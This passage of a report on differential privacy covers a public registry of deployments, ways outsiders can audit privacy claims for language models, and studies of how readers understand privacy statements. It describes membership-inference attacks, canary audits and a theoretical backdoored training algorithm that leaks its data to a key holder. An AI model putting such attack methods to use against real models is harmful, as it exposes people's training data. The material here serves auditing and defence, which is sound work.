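A list on one person's blog may not last, and researchers had proposed a more permanent record before the list existed. In 2019 Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed people who use DP and called for an "Epsilon Registry", a public database of the choices that organizations had made. Dwork still sees the need for one when she gives talks. In *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*, a news item from Harvard's engineering school, she says that the first question from a general audience is always "How should we choose epsilon?"

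Oblivious, an Irish privacy start-up, built a first version of a registry of differential privacy deployments in 2024. It then worked with OpenDP, an open-source software project based at Harvard, on the registry that went online in September 2025. At the same time, in a draft report for NIST, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) proposed that the agency host it.

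NIST doesn't seem to have taken over the registry on schedule. The slides for the February presentation *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026) list a revised report for around April, a public plan for around June and a launch by NIST for around August. In the spring, Harvard SEAS described NIST's final decision as pending. On 30 May, NIST's page for the draft still listed only the first version, and so did the page of Salil Vadhan, one of the organizers, on 17 August. OpenDP's version remains available.

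NIST may have become a more awkward host for the registry since June 2026, when its parent, the US Department of Commerce, banned "noise infusion" from all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, reads the order as aimed at DP, though it also covers other random methods. In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork and other researchers (2026) argue that the result will be less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. The order doesn't mention the registry, and neither Desfontaines nor Dwork connects the two. But it stops new DP releases from the Census Bureau, which in 2008 became the first organization to use DP in practice.

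### The deployment card and its tiers

Each registry entry is a "deployment card", a form partly inspired by model cards. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Elena Ghazi and Salil Vadhan designed it and describe it in *Practitioners' Perspectives*. Because many organizations won't publish everything, entries come in three tiers:

| Tier | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Who published the data or model, what it is for, a description, the date, the region and the sector |
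| 2 | All of tier 1, plus the variant of DP, the privacy unit, the parameters, whether the setting is central or local, and whether there will be further releases |
| 3 | All of tier 2, plus the exact definition of neighbouring datasets, anything published without protection, whom people have to trust, the accounting, any tuning, the algorithms and the reasons for these choices |

A tier measures how much the organization has disclosed. OpenDP's *Deployments Registry* notes that a tier does not measure "the quality of the deployment". A company could earn tier 3 for a guarantee as weak as ε = 1,000 if it described the guarantee in enough detail, while a very private system with a short description would stay in tier 1.

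VaultGemma's model card contains roughly enough for tier 2, if "individual examples" counts as a privacy unit. The technical report would supply most of tier 3, including the definition of neighbouring datasets and the accounting. Google would still have to state who people have to trust and whether it tracked the privacy loss from tuning. "We didn't track it" would be an acceptable answer, since the question on the form is how the organization did so, "if at all".

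The form covers nearly everything in the checklist by Ponomareva and colleagues, but it had to work for census tables as well as language models. It has no separate field for pretraining on public data, the largest gap in many claims about private models. A developer could mention this under unprotected quantities or in the notes, where a reader comparing two models might miss it. The form also has no field for dataset size, which readers need to judge δ. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest adding the approximate number of privacy units.

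### Who checks the entries

Under the draft plan, anyone could join a public working group at NIST, with a steering committee for strategy and an editorial board to review entries. The board would have three to nine members, ideally drawn from universities, professional bodies, industry, law firms and regulators, and members would have to step aside when they had a conflict of interest. NIST would keep the final say over all content. (The draft needs another edit, since it requires at least six members to be present for any decision, and a board of three could never make one.)

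Every answer on a card would carry a label showing its source: a peer-reviewed paper, a formal company publication, a signed statement from an authorized employee, or something weaker, such as a blog post. The registry would reject hearsay and purely promotional material. Altman and colleagues describe a company's own submission as a "promise" about its practices at a particular time. That could give the entry some force, because a regulator such as the FTC can act on a specific promise that turns out to be false.

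The editors, however, would check only that an entry is complete, consistent and plausible, and would not review any code. The draft allows two editors to mark an answer as "Verified" once they have compared it with its source or interviewed a company representative. OhmConnect's ε of 0.843 might have earned that label because it matches the published paper, unless an editor happened to redo the calculation. Many readers would take "Verified" to mean that someone had tested the guarantee, so "Matches source" would be a more accurate label.

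OpenDP's current process is less demanding. According to OpenDP's *deployments-registry-data*, a contributor copies a template file, fills it in and submits it through GitHub, a site for sharing code. Software checks the format, and reviewers should respond within a week. For new contributors, reviewers also compare a few answers with the original source. This process is easy for anyone who writes DP software, but probably not for a company lawyer.

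### What practitioners think of the registry

Nanayakkara and colleagues filled a prototype with entries for 21 real deployments, which they wrote themselves from public documents. Ten deployments were in tier 3, eight in tier 2 and three in tier 1. They chose the deployments for variety, and partly for how much documentation existed, so the tier counts don't show how complete differential privacy statements usually are.

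The researchers then watched 16 practitioners use the prototype for about an hour each. The participants had to read about a deployment they knew, pick a good deployment and a poor one, plan a new one and look for emerging norms. Fourteen had PhDs, and the group rated its familiarity with differential privacy at 4.5 out of 5 on average. The researchers found the participants through their own professional contacts, so the group was probably friendlier to the idea than most companies would be.

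Even these experts learned details about deployments they already knew, such as the algorithm Apple uses to count emojis. The details were all public, so this is fairly strong evidence that they are hard to find.

The researchers told participants that tiers didn't measure quality, but many still used them to judge it. One saw the empty columns in the lower tiers and guessed that those deployments were worse. Another assumed that missing information meant a bad decision. This suspicion is reasonable if companies hide their weak points, but it puts a company that publishes a little at a disadvantage to one that stays out of the registry.

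Several participants raised the legal risk. One said that anything a company is too open about can be "eventually used against you", by critics or by regulators. Another pointed out that an entry reveals that the company uses the sensitive data, which the public may not have known. A third expected people inside companies to see an entry as a liability. The participant who worried about regulators also thought that the registry could win over a company's lawyers, because lawyers like precedents and other companies' entries would provide them. The lawyers may still be reluctant to approve an entry for their own company.

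Participants disagreed about whether taking part was worth the effort. One would join if it took almost no effort but otherwise had "better things to do", while two others said they would add their own deployments. Effort is a poor excuse for not disclosing these details about a large model. Google, for example, trained VaultGemma on 2,048 specialized chips and had already written most of the answers in its technical report.

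Participants worried about false entries, spam and entries that go out of date when a company changes its parameters. Several suggested moderating the registry with a system like Wikipedia's, in which trusted editors review contributions. One proposed that large technology companies pay for expert reviewers. Another wanted academics in charge, since they have less reason to make any company look good, and a third feared that big companies and governments would end up running the registry.

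Some participants also feared that newcomers would copy whatever was popular in the registry, even if it was a poor choice. With 21 entries, a few large companies could set the norm by accident. Another participant planned to aim for an ε in the best 5% or 10% of the registry, which would push standards up, but still wanted the registry to discourage rankings because organizations with weak guarantees would otherwise stay away.

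Participants also noticed that few entries were for machine-learning models. One knew of large companies that train models with DP and suspected that the companies don't disclose this because they aren't confident that the protection works as well for models as for simple statistics. This is one person's guess, but it fits Desfontaines's list, where most of the projects with complete figures publish statistics.

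To reduce the work, Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest that DP software should save the details of each run in a file that developers can upload. The file could include ε, δ, the algorithm and the definition of neighbouring datasets. Because these details would come from the code that ran, the entry would also be easier to check than one based on a paper. For existing deployments, they have experimented with using a language model to fill in the card from public documents and mark each answer as stated, inferred or missing, with a supporting quotation. A person with DP expertise would still have to review the result. Someone would also have to write the intended use and the reasons for each choice, since neither is in the code.

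## Can an outsider check a privacy claim?

The editors of the proposed NIST registry would compare a company's ε with the document it came from, but they wouldn't check whether the document was right, which is hard to do from outside. An outsider with a good attack can sometimes show that a DP statement is false, but showing that one is true takes the developer's cooperation, and even then the outsider usually has to take something on trust.

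### Upper and lower bounds

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper bound on leakage, as long as the software does what the proof describes. An attack gives a lower bound, because the model leaks at least as much as the attack recovered. The link between them is the trade-off curve, which for a given ε and δ limits every membership inference attack:

share of members found ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

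Suppose an attacker finds 30% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. If we ignore δ, e^ε must be at least 30, so ε is at least 3.4 and a claim of ε = 2 is false. If the attacker finds only 2% of members, the lower bound on ε is 0.7. That bound is compatible with ε = 2, but also with ε = 200 or no guarantee, since a better attack might find far more members.

Someone who can only query the finished model can't verify a differential privacy guarantee, even in principle. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, every private training algorithm has a counterfeit that behaves the same when queried, except that it gives the whole training dataset to anyone who knows a secret key. The counterfeit has no differential privacy guarantee, and no amount of ordinary querying would reveal that. A deliberate backdoor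 of this kind is far-fetched, but querying can also miss an accidental bug.

### Two older cases: Apple and backpropagation clipping

In 2017 Apple was using DP to collect statistics from Macs and iPhones but hadn't published its ε. Researchers found the values in configuration files on the devices, as *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) describes. They also looked at a test version of the next iPhone system, in which ε for each emoji record had gone from 1 to 2, and one report could contain ten such records instead of one. By simple addition, that takes the bound for the emoji records in a report from 1 to 20. Across all data types, the privacy loss that Apple allowed per day had risen by at least 29. The researchers warned that Apple could weaken the guarantee like this without anyone's knowledge. (It has since published parameters for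 several uses.)

Outside researchers could check Apple's differential privacy claim because Apple used the local setting, so the software that added the noise ran on devices the researchers owned. When a company trains a model on its own servers, outsiders have no copy of that software to inspect.

In the second case, *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022) proposed a variant of the training method DP-SGD. With the published code, a model could reach 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, about 30 times better than the state of the art.

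Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, tested that code. They took one digit image, gave it the wrong label and drew a checkerboard in its corner. They trained 100,000 models with this image in the data and 100,000 without it, then guessed "included" whenever a model's error on the image fell below a threshold. The guess was right for 4,922 of the models that had seen the image and wrong for 174 of those that hadn't. After a generous allowance for chance, the rates were at least 4.491% and at most 0.274%, which gives:

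ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.8

The true ε was therefore more than ten times the published one. The code clipped gradients that the software had already divided by the batch size, then divided by the batch size again when calculating how much noise to add. With 4,096 images in a batch, the noise was 4,096 times too small. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began correcting the noise. Two of them, Joseph Near and David Darais, later wrote NIST's guidelines, whose draft warns against writing one's own DP software, so experts can make this mistake too. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar earlier errors.

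### Shuffled batches

The most widespread error is a mismatch between the privacy proof and the way the software samples data, rather than a coding mistake. The usual proof for DP-SGD assumes that the program picks the examples for each batch independently of one another, which is called Poisson sampling. Most software instead shuffles the dataset and divides it into batches of fixed size, because this is much faster and computer chips handle equal batches better. Developers then calculate ε as if they had used Poisson sampling. The habit goes back to 2016, when "Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" introduced the now-standard form of DP-SGD. "Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" described shuffling in practice but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

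The difference between Poisson sampling and shuffling affects privacy, though people treated it as harmless for years. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed that with 10,000 steps, a noise level of σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Poisson accounting gives an ε below 1.96. The true ε with shuffling is above 10.99, which is practically the same as without shuffling.

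Fixed batches leak more information because the other records help reveal which batch Alice's record is in. Imagine a worst case with batches of 100, in which every other record subtracts 1 from the sum of gradients and Alice's adds 1. A batch without Alice sums to −100, and the batch with her sums to −98, or −99 if a blank replaces her record. The attacker knows what all the other batches should sum to, so the odd one tends to stand out even after noise is added. With Poisson sampling, Alice's presence in a batch doesn't affect which other records are in it.

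Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured how much this matters for published models. They took all 101 combinations of settings from two well-known papers, one on image classifiers and one on language models, and found more leakage than the Poisson figure allows in about two thirds of them. These are the largest gaps for four of the datasets:

| Training data | Reported ε | Measured ε, at least |
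|---|---|---|
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (conversations) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| Places-365 (photos of places) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 6.24 | 6.39 |

The language models did worst, probably because their developers had added little noise, to preserve quality. The image paper discloses the shuffling. The language-model paper doesn't mention it, and Annamalai and colleagues found it only by reading the code.

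The researchers took these measurements on a simplified version of DP-SGD, with an attacker who controlled the gradients of all the other records. A DP guarantee must hold even against such an attacker, so the reported figures are wrong. But when they tried a weaker attacker, who could insert only one gradient, the measured leakage stayed below the reported ε in every setting they tested. The tests provide no evidence that a realistic attacker would have learned more about anyone than the developers claimed.

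Some programs don't shuffle the data properly. They form the batches first and then shuffle only their order, or they shuffle within a small window of the data. Annamalai and colleagues found such shortcuts in 2.6% of the public repositories they searched, all for non-private training. In a private run with a nominal ε of 0.1, shuffling only the order of the batches raised the measured ε to 1.00.

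A developer can avoid the problem by actually using Poisson sampling, and *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical way to do so on large datasets. Another option is random allocation, in which each record goes into a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. Its guarantee is close to Poisson's, although *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) finds that it is weaker in some cases. Yet many large-scale implementations still use shuffling, according to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026). A statement that gives ε without the sampling method therefore deserves some suspicion.

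### Bugs in the standard libraries

Using a well-known library is safer than writing one's own code, but not entirely safe. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source DP libraries and found 13 violations. (One of the researchers is Desfontaines, and two work at Oblivious, the start-up that built the first registry.) Their tool runs a program on two neighbouring datasets with identical random noise. It then checks whether the values entering each noisy step differ by more than the declared limit, and whether any step that shouldn't depend on the data differs between the two runs.

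Diffprivlib's linear regression is supposed to scale its noise to the largest value a feature can take, but it used only the lower limit. For an age between 0 and 100, it could add no noise at all. The synthetic-data tool from MOSTLY AI sometimes ran two noisy computations on the same column and counted only one, so it reported a privacy loss of ε when the true loss was 2ε. In Opacus, a popular library for DP-SGD, training depends on the exact size of the dataset, which breaks an add-or-remove guarantee. This matters only for small datasets, but someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier and it was still there.

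Most of the bugs were in software for tables and synthetic data. The tool found none in the versions it tested of JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy, which developers use to train neural networks. It stopped at the first bug in each program, so there may be more than 13.

### How a privacy audit works

Tramèr's test was a privacy audit, a planned attack on one's own or someone else's training method in which the auditor already knows the answers. Audits of language models work the same way. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) describe a recent audit at Google, in which they fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on emails from the collapsed energy company Enron.

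1. **Write canaries.** A canary is a made-up record that the auditor plants in the data. The team had Gemma write emails at a setting that makes its choice of words erratic, so the results were odd enough to leave a trace but still looked like emails.
2. **Split them at random.** They put 3,000 canaries into the training data and kept another 3,000 out.
3. **Train** the model as usual.
4. **Score each canary.** The score is how much more likely the model finds the text after fine-tuning than before.
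5. **Guess.** Canaries that score above a threshold count as "included".
6. **Convert** the success rate into a lower bound, which this team states as μ.

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) gives a formula that an auditor can use to get a lower bound on ε when δ = 0. If a fair coin flip decided whether each canary was included, the auditor's guess about a canary is correct with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The auditor may skip doubtful canaries. Suppose 90 of 100 guesses are right. The raw estimate of ε is ln(90/10), or 2.2. Allowing for luck at 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as low as 83.6%, so the auditor can claim only that ε is at least ln(0.836/0.164), about 1.6.

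By the same formula, 100 guesses without a mistake prove only that ε is at least 3.5. To refute a claim of ε = 8 this way, the auditor would need almost 9,000 guesses without a mistake.

The Google team recommends planting canaries in the run that produces the final model. This avoids a second run and tests the model that people will use. Because the canaries contain nobody's data, the auditor can read them freely and plant the same one several times. Repeated canaries test how well the model protects a secret that appears in, say, ten emails, which an ε for single examples does not measure.

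### Many runs or one

Tramèr's team trained over 250,000 small models, which took eight graphics processors 50 hours. They say 1,000 models and about eight processor-hours would have been enough to refute, with 99% confidence, the claim that ε = 0.21. Even 1,000 training runs would be impractical for checking the privacy of a large language model.

In exchange for the cost, many-run audits can get arbitrarily close to the true ε with the right datasets and enough runs. One-run audits, which plant many canaries at once, cannot always do so. Keinan and colleagues identify three reasons:

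- The method may expose only a few records. A program that publishes one random person's record is a disaster for that person, but an auditor who has to guess about thousands of canaries gets nearly all of them right only by luck.
- The method may fail rarely. If it publishes everything once in a thousand runs, a single run will probably look fine.
- The canaries get in each other's way. Training adds their effects together, so each one blurs the traces of the others. This is the main obstacle for DP-SGD.

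Even so, one-run audits have improved quickly. For an image classifier with ε = 8, the original 2023 method gives a lower bound on ε of about 3.3, and a later one gives about 4.7. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reaches 6.7 by using each canary's full score, which earlier methods reduced to a yes or no. If these ratios held at higher values, a bug would have to push the true ε to about 9.5 before the newest method detected it, compared with about 19 for the original. The method in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) detected the batch-size bug at every claimed ε tested, whereas an earlier one-run method missed it at the larger values.

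The figure of 6.7, however, depends on an auditor who can see every noisy update during training and plant artificial gradients instead of ordinary images. With canary images, *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports lower bounds of only 0.7 to 1.0 for a classifier with ε = 10, and close to zero for one with ε = 1, with large differences from run to run. Artificial gradients also skip part of the software. In their review of the field, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) point out that audits which modify the training program can miss a large class of bugs. They found no audit of DP-SGD that needed little computation, came close to the true ε and was faithful to the real software all at once.

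For language models, the result of a privacy test depends heavily on the canary used. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted several kinds of canary during pretraining, each only once. A canary made with random numerical noise revealed the most leakage, and one built around a rare token revealed less. A standard attack on ordinary text found none, so a developer who ran only that attack could have reported no leakage from the same training run.

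Outsiders usually can't plant test records in a model's training data. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, call the result an "accountability gap", since the models with the greatest privacy risks are also the hardest for independent researchers to test. Their alternative uses records known to be in the training data, such as old Wikipedia pages, and others known not to be, such as pages written later. But old and new text differ anyway, so an attacker could separate books published before 2020 from books published after 2023 by their vocabulary, even if the model had learned nothing. The researchers therefore estimate how easily the two groups can be told apart without the model, and then count only what the model adds. This correction works if the groups overlap enough. They have tested it on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language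 model much older and smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

### What "no memorisation" leaves out

Many developers report a test instead of claiming an ε. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on those models, states, "We observed no personal information in the outputs characterized as memorization." The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says nearly the same. For Gemma 3, Google ran the same kind of 50-token test as for VaultGemma and looked for personal information among the matches. If the model repeated somebody's name and phone number but reworded the sentences around them, the output wouldn't count as a match, so Google wouldn't check it for personal information. *Gemini 2.5* interprets the result as a low rate, below Google's detection thresholds, instead of zero.

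The result of a test also depends on how the model's output is sampled. The standard test takes the most likely token at every step, but users normally get output with some randomness. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes a training passage that the standard test misses because one of its tokens is only the second most likely. With random sampling, the model produces the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so someone who asks ten times has an 83% chance of seeing it at least once.

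Average results can hide the risk to the most vulnerable people. If a model completely exposes 100 of 100,000 records and reveals nothing about the rest, an attack that guesses whether a record was in the training data will be right 50.05% of the time, barely better than chance. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) examined five defenses that had done well in average-case tests. None gave effective protection against attacks that were adapted to each defense and aimed at canaries, which are test records that imitate the most vulnerable data.

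The attacks may be weaker than they look. Researchers usually judge a membership inference attack by how well it separates known members from known non-members, but in many test datasets the members are older text and the non-members are newer. *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on language models, tested six such datasets with a simple word-counting program that had no access to the model, and the program separated members from non-members in all six. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences of the same kind between members and non-members in most recent text and image benchmarks.

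An attack that detects a text's date rather than whether the model trained on it can make a harmless model look leaky. The same attack finds little on a fair test, so a developer can truthfully but misleadingly report that a "state-of-the-art attack" failed. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a fair test for open models that come with their training data and with copies saved partway through training. It takes a copy from the halfway point and compares text the model has already seen with text it hasn't yet reached, which differ only by chance because the training order was random. An outsider can't do this with a closed model, and *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can then measure an attack's false-alarm rate properly.

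A model that resists a weak attack isn't necessarily safe. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tested an attack that trains many comparison models and so needs much more compute than earlier ones. This attack clearly beat guessing on pretrained language models where those had failed.

A test result is therefore worth publishing only with enough detail for a reader to judge how hard the developer looked:

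- the attack, what the attacker could see, and the prompts and sampling settings
- how many records the developer tested, and how it chose them
- the share of members found at a low false-alarm rate, such as 1%, with a margin of error
- the result for planted canaries or other worst-case records, and how often each appeared in the data
- whether the same attack succeeds on a comparable model trained without protection

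Without a non-private run for comparison, a reader can't tell whether an attack failed because the model protects its data or because the attack was weak. *UniAud* (2025) includes such a run in its audits for this reason. A good claim is much more informative than "no detectable memorisation". An invented example would be: "We planted 3,000 made-up emails once each and held back 3,000. At a 1% false-alarm rate, our attack found 60 of the planted emails, where guessing would find 30. On a model trained without DP, it found 1,400."

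### Four routes to assurance

A developer who wants outsiders to believe a DP statement has four main options:

| Route | What it establishes | Cost | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open code | Outsiders can compare the program with the proof | Low | Common for DP libraries, partial for Gboard |
| Audit by a third party | A lower bound on leakage | From one training run to thousands | Mostly researchers, on small or open models |
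| Trusted hardware | The declared procedure ran | A modest slowdown | Research |
| Cryptographic proof | The declared procedure ran, without trust in a chip maker | High | Research |

Outsiders have checked privacy claims most successfully when the code was open. Researchers found the batch-size bug, the undisclosed shuffling and the 13 library violations because they could read or run the software. Some libraries, such as OpenDP, also let developers combine only components that experts have already checked, though moving an existing system to one of these libraries can mean rewriting much of it. The weakness of open code is that the published program may not be the one the company runs.

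Trusted hardware addresses that weakness. Some processors contain a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't tamper with and that can sign a record of what happened inside it. Training a large model requires graphics processors, and older ones have no such area. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the sealed area of the main processor monitors DP-SGD as it runs on ordinary graphics processors and produces evidence that they followed the procedure. The slowdown is modest, but the public has to trust the chip's maker.

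A zero-knowledge proof avoids even that, because it is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a computation was done correctly without showing them the data. With a system called Confidential-DPproof, a developer can prove to an auditor that it trained a model with DP-SGD while keeping both the model and the data secret, as *PAC to the Future* (2026) explains. The obstacle is the computing time needed to produce the proof. *zkDL* (2023), an early system for proving ordinary training, needed just under a second per step for a network with 10 million parameters and 64 examples per batch. VaultGemma has 100 times as many parameters and about 8,000 times as many examples per batch. If proving time grew in proportion to both, which is a crude assumption, each of its 100,000 steps would take about nine days to prove. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* describes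 proofs that take less computation to check than the training took to run, but for a simpler class of problems than neural networks.

As Cebere and colleagues note in their study of libraries, even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that the program matched its description, not that the description justifies the claimed ε. If a developer declares shuffled batches and Poisson accounting, both hardware-based and cryptographic proofs will certify an incorrect ε.

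The developer also chooses the data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) criticizes Confidential-DPproof because the auditor learns that some dataset went through DP-SGD, but not where the dataset came from. A hospital could enter each patient fifty times under slightly different names and still obtain a valid proof of ε = 1 per record. One remedy is for every person to sign their own record with a cryptographic key, so that the proof can also cover whose data it is. That might work for patients who enroll in a study, but people whose posts are scraped from the web haven't signed anything.

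## Do readers understand differential privacy statements?

A DP statement can mislead readers even when it is true and well checked. Most lay readers misunderstand the descriptions of DP that companies and newspapers have used. Researchers have found that explanations help when they give the odds of a leak or list who could still see the data. Experts largely agree on what a statement should contain, but not on which values are acceptable.

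The user studies measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Comprehension is whether readers correctly answer factual questions about the protection. Trust is whether they believe the organization will protect their data. Willingness to share is whether they say they would share it. A clear explanation of a weak guarantee should make people less willing to share, so greater willingness to share doesn't by itself show that an explanation is good.

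### What common descriptions lead people to believe

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 published descriptions of DP, mostly from companies and the media, and condensed them into six typical ones. One called DP "the gold standard in data privacy and protection". Another said that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset". The researchers then surveyed 1,208 online workers in the US. Each person imagined being asked for either their salary or medical records, read one description or none, and judged whether various leaks were possible.

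Every description made people more confident that at least one kind of leak was impossible. The "almost no risk" description had the broadest effect. It multiplied the odds that people would rule out a leak to hackers by 2.6, and a leak to police with a court order by 1.9. (These are odds, not probabilities. Doubling the odds raises a 40% chance to about 57%.)

That confidence is justified in the local setting, where people's own devices add the noise, but in the central setting hackers or the police may still be able to get the original data. Most of the 76 descriptions didn't mention the setting.

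In a separate survey, Cummings and colleagues asked 1,216 people which leaks mattered to them. They then told each person how likely those leaks were and asked whether they would share their information. The last column compares people who heard that there was "no risk" with those who heard that the risk was high.

| Who might learn the data | People who care | Central DP prevents it | Local DP prevents it | Odds of sharing at "no risk" |
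|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another organization that receives the data | 60% | No | Yes | 2.0 times as high |
| The organization that collects it | 55% | No | Yes | 1.6 times |
| Hackers | 52% | No | Yes | 3.0 times |
| A data analyst at the organization | 44% | No | Yes | No clear effect |
| Anyone who sees published graphs | 41% | Yes | Yes | No clear effect |
| Police with a court order | 40% | No | Yes | 2.1 times |

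A typical central deployment prevents only the leak through published graphs. Relatively few people cared about that leak, and it didn't clearly affect their decision. For a trained model, the published model takes the place of the graphs. People may care more about a chatbot that could reveal their medical history than about a bar chart, but the survey didn't cover this.

People's expectations about the leaks were right about half the time when judged against the central setting, and less than half the time when judged against the local setting. None of the six descriptions clearly changed people's willingness to share. Cummings and colleagues think this is because the description a person read was often irrelevant to the leak that worried them.

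### Trust without understanding

An earlier study, *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020), did find that promising DP made people more willing to share. In one experiment, the researchers showed people descriptions of DP and asked for highly sensitive information, which about 48% agreed to share. Of the 133 who agreed, 82 cited the privacy protection as at least part of their reason, but only 28 of those 82 showed some understanding of it. One wrote that it "sounds like a viable and trustworthy type of protection technique".

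Some of the other 54 may have understood more than their short written reasons showed, but the responses are still fairly direct evidence that people sometimes trust a description because it sounds technical. Cummings and colleagues attribute the different results on sharing partly to method. The earlier descriptions were longer, and some experiments removed people who twice failed a comprehension question. Outside a laboratory, people who misunderstand a privacy notice can still agree to it.

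### Explaining ε by its odds

None of these descriptions included ε. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of explaining ε on 963 American adults. Participants imagined that their employer was asking staff whether they felt supported by their manager, and that they wanted to answer "no" but feared retaliation. The manager would see only a noisy count of the "no" answers.

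The researchers calculated the odds for a worst case in which the manager knows that everyone else answered "yes". The true count is then 0 or 1, depending on this one employee. The company adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε, and the manager concludes that the employee said "no" if the published number is above ½. If the employee stayed out of the survey, this happens only when the noise exceeds ½, which has a probability of:

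½ · e^(−ε/2)

At ε = 0.5, that is about 0.39. If the employee answered "no", the manager draws the right conclusion with a probability of 1 − 0.39, or 0.61.

| ε | Reports out of 100 that make the manager suspect someone who stayed out | Reports out of 100 that expose someone who answered "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

The last row shows readers that ε = 4, a value many experts consider good, would give this employee little protection. But the table's numbers apply only to this kind of noise and query. In general, ε = 2 with δ = 0 allows a figure as high as 88, where the table has 82, so a developer who copied the table for another method could understate the risk.

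One group read the odds in words, and a second read them in words and saw them as rows of icons. A third group saw five sample reports for each choice, some with fractional or negative counts. The table below compares each group's comprehension with that of people who read a version of the story without any privacy protection, which is easy to understand. It compares each group's sharing with that of people who read a description of DP without ε.

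| Explanation | Odds of a higher comprehension score | Odds of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Odds in words | No clear difference | More than 2 times as high |
| Odds in words and icons | 2.4 times as high | Nearly 2 times |
| Sample reports | 0.3 times | Nearly 4 times |

Participants who saw the sample reports understood the least and shared the most. Perhaps a report of "−1.3 employees" looks so scrambled that people assume it is safe, but that is a guess, and the researchers didn't measure trust. A company that judged explanations by how many people signed up would choose the sample reports.

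People were more likely to feel they had enough information to decide with the odds explanations than with the description that left out ε, but they didn't feel they understood the protection any better. Across all three explanations, people's odds of sharing fell by about 19% for each extra unit of ε, so they were less than half as high at ε = 4 as at ε = 0.1. People with stronger number skills scored higher on comprehension, so some readers will not understand even the odds explanations.

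### Showing who can still see the data

In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) used a privacy label to address the confusion between local and central DP. The label has a row for each of five groups, such as hackers or police with a court order, and shows whether that group might see a person's information with and without the protection.

The researchers first tried labels, metaphors and diagrams on 24 people. Five of the eight people who saw diagrams called them confusing. The diagram of central DP showed hackers on the unprotected side of a "privacy barrier", yet two of the four people who saw it said that the barrier would keep hackers out. The researchers dropped the diagrams. They also replaced the lock icons on the labels with arrows, partly because locks made people think of encryption, which either protects data or doesn't.

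They then surveyed 698 people using a medical-records scenario. Participants saw the label, a short account of the process ("your data will be randomly modified"), a metaphor in which the data wears a disguise, or a combination of these. The table compares several of these versions with the best text from Aiping Xiong's 2020 study.

| Explanation | Correct answers out of five | Odds of feeling they understood | Odds of trusting the organization |
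|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1.2 more | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Label and process | 1.0 more | No clear effect | 2.0 times as high |
| Label and metaphor | 1.3 more | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Process and metaphor | No clear effect | 1.8 times as high | No clear effect |
| All three | 1.0 more | No clear effect | No clear effect |

No explanation changed willingness to share. Describing the process and the metaphor together made people feel that they understood but didn't improve their answers. Adding the process to the label seems to have raised trust, but not comprehension, compared with the label alone. Smart and colleagues take this as a reason to include a little about how DP works, which many of their participants asked for. But the trust effect disappeared when the explanation also included the metaphor, so it may be a chance result among many comparisons.

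The gain in comprehension is more convincing because it appeared in all four versions with a label. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been "teaching to the test", since the rows of the label answer the survey's questions. That is a fair way to design a label if those are the right questions. A bigger limitation is that the label describes protection as all or nothing and assumes a small ε. At ε = 20, the statement that a viewer of published graphs "will not be able to see your information" could be false.

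### Other metaphors and pictures

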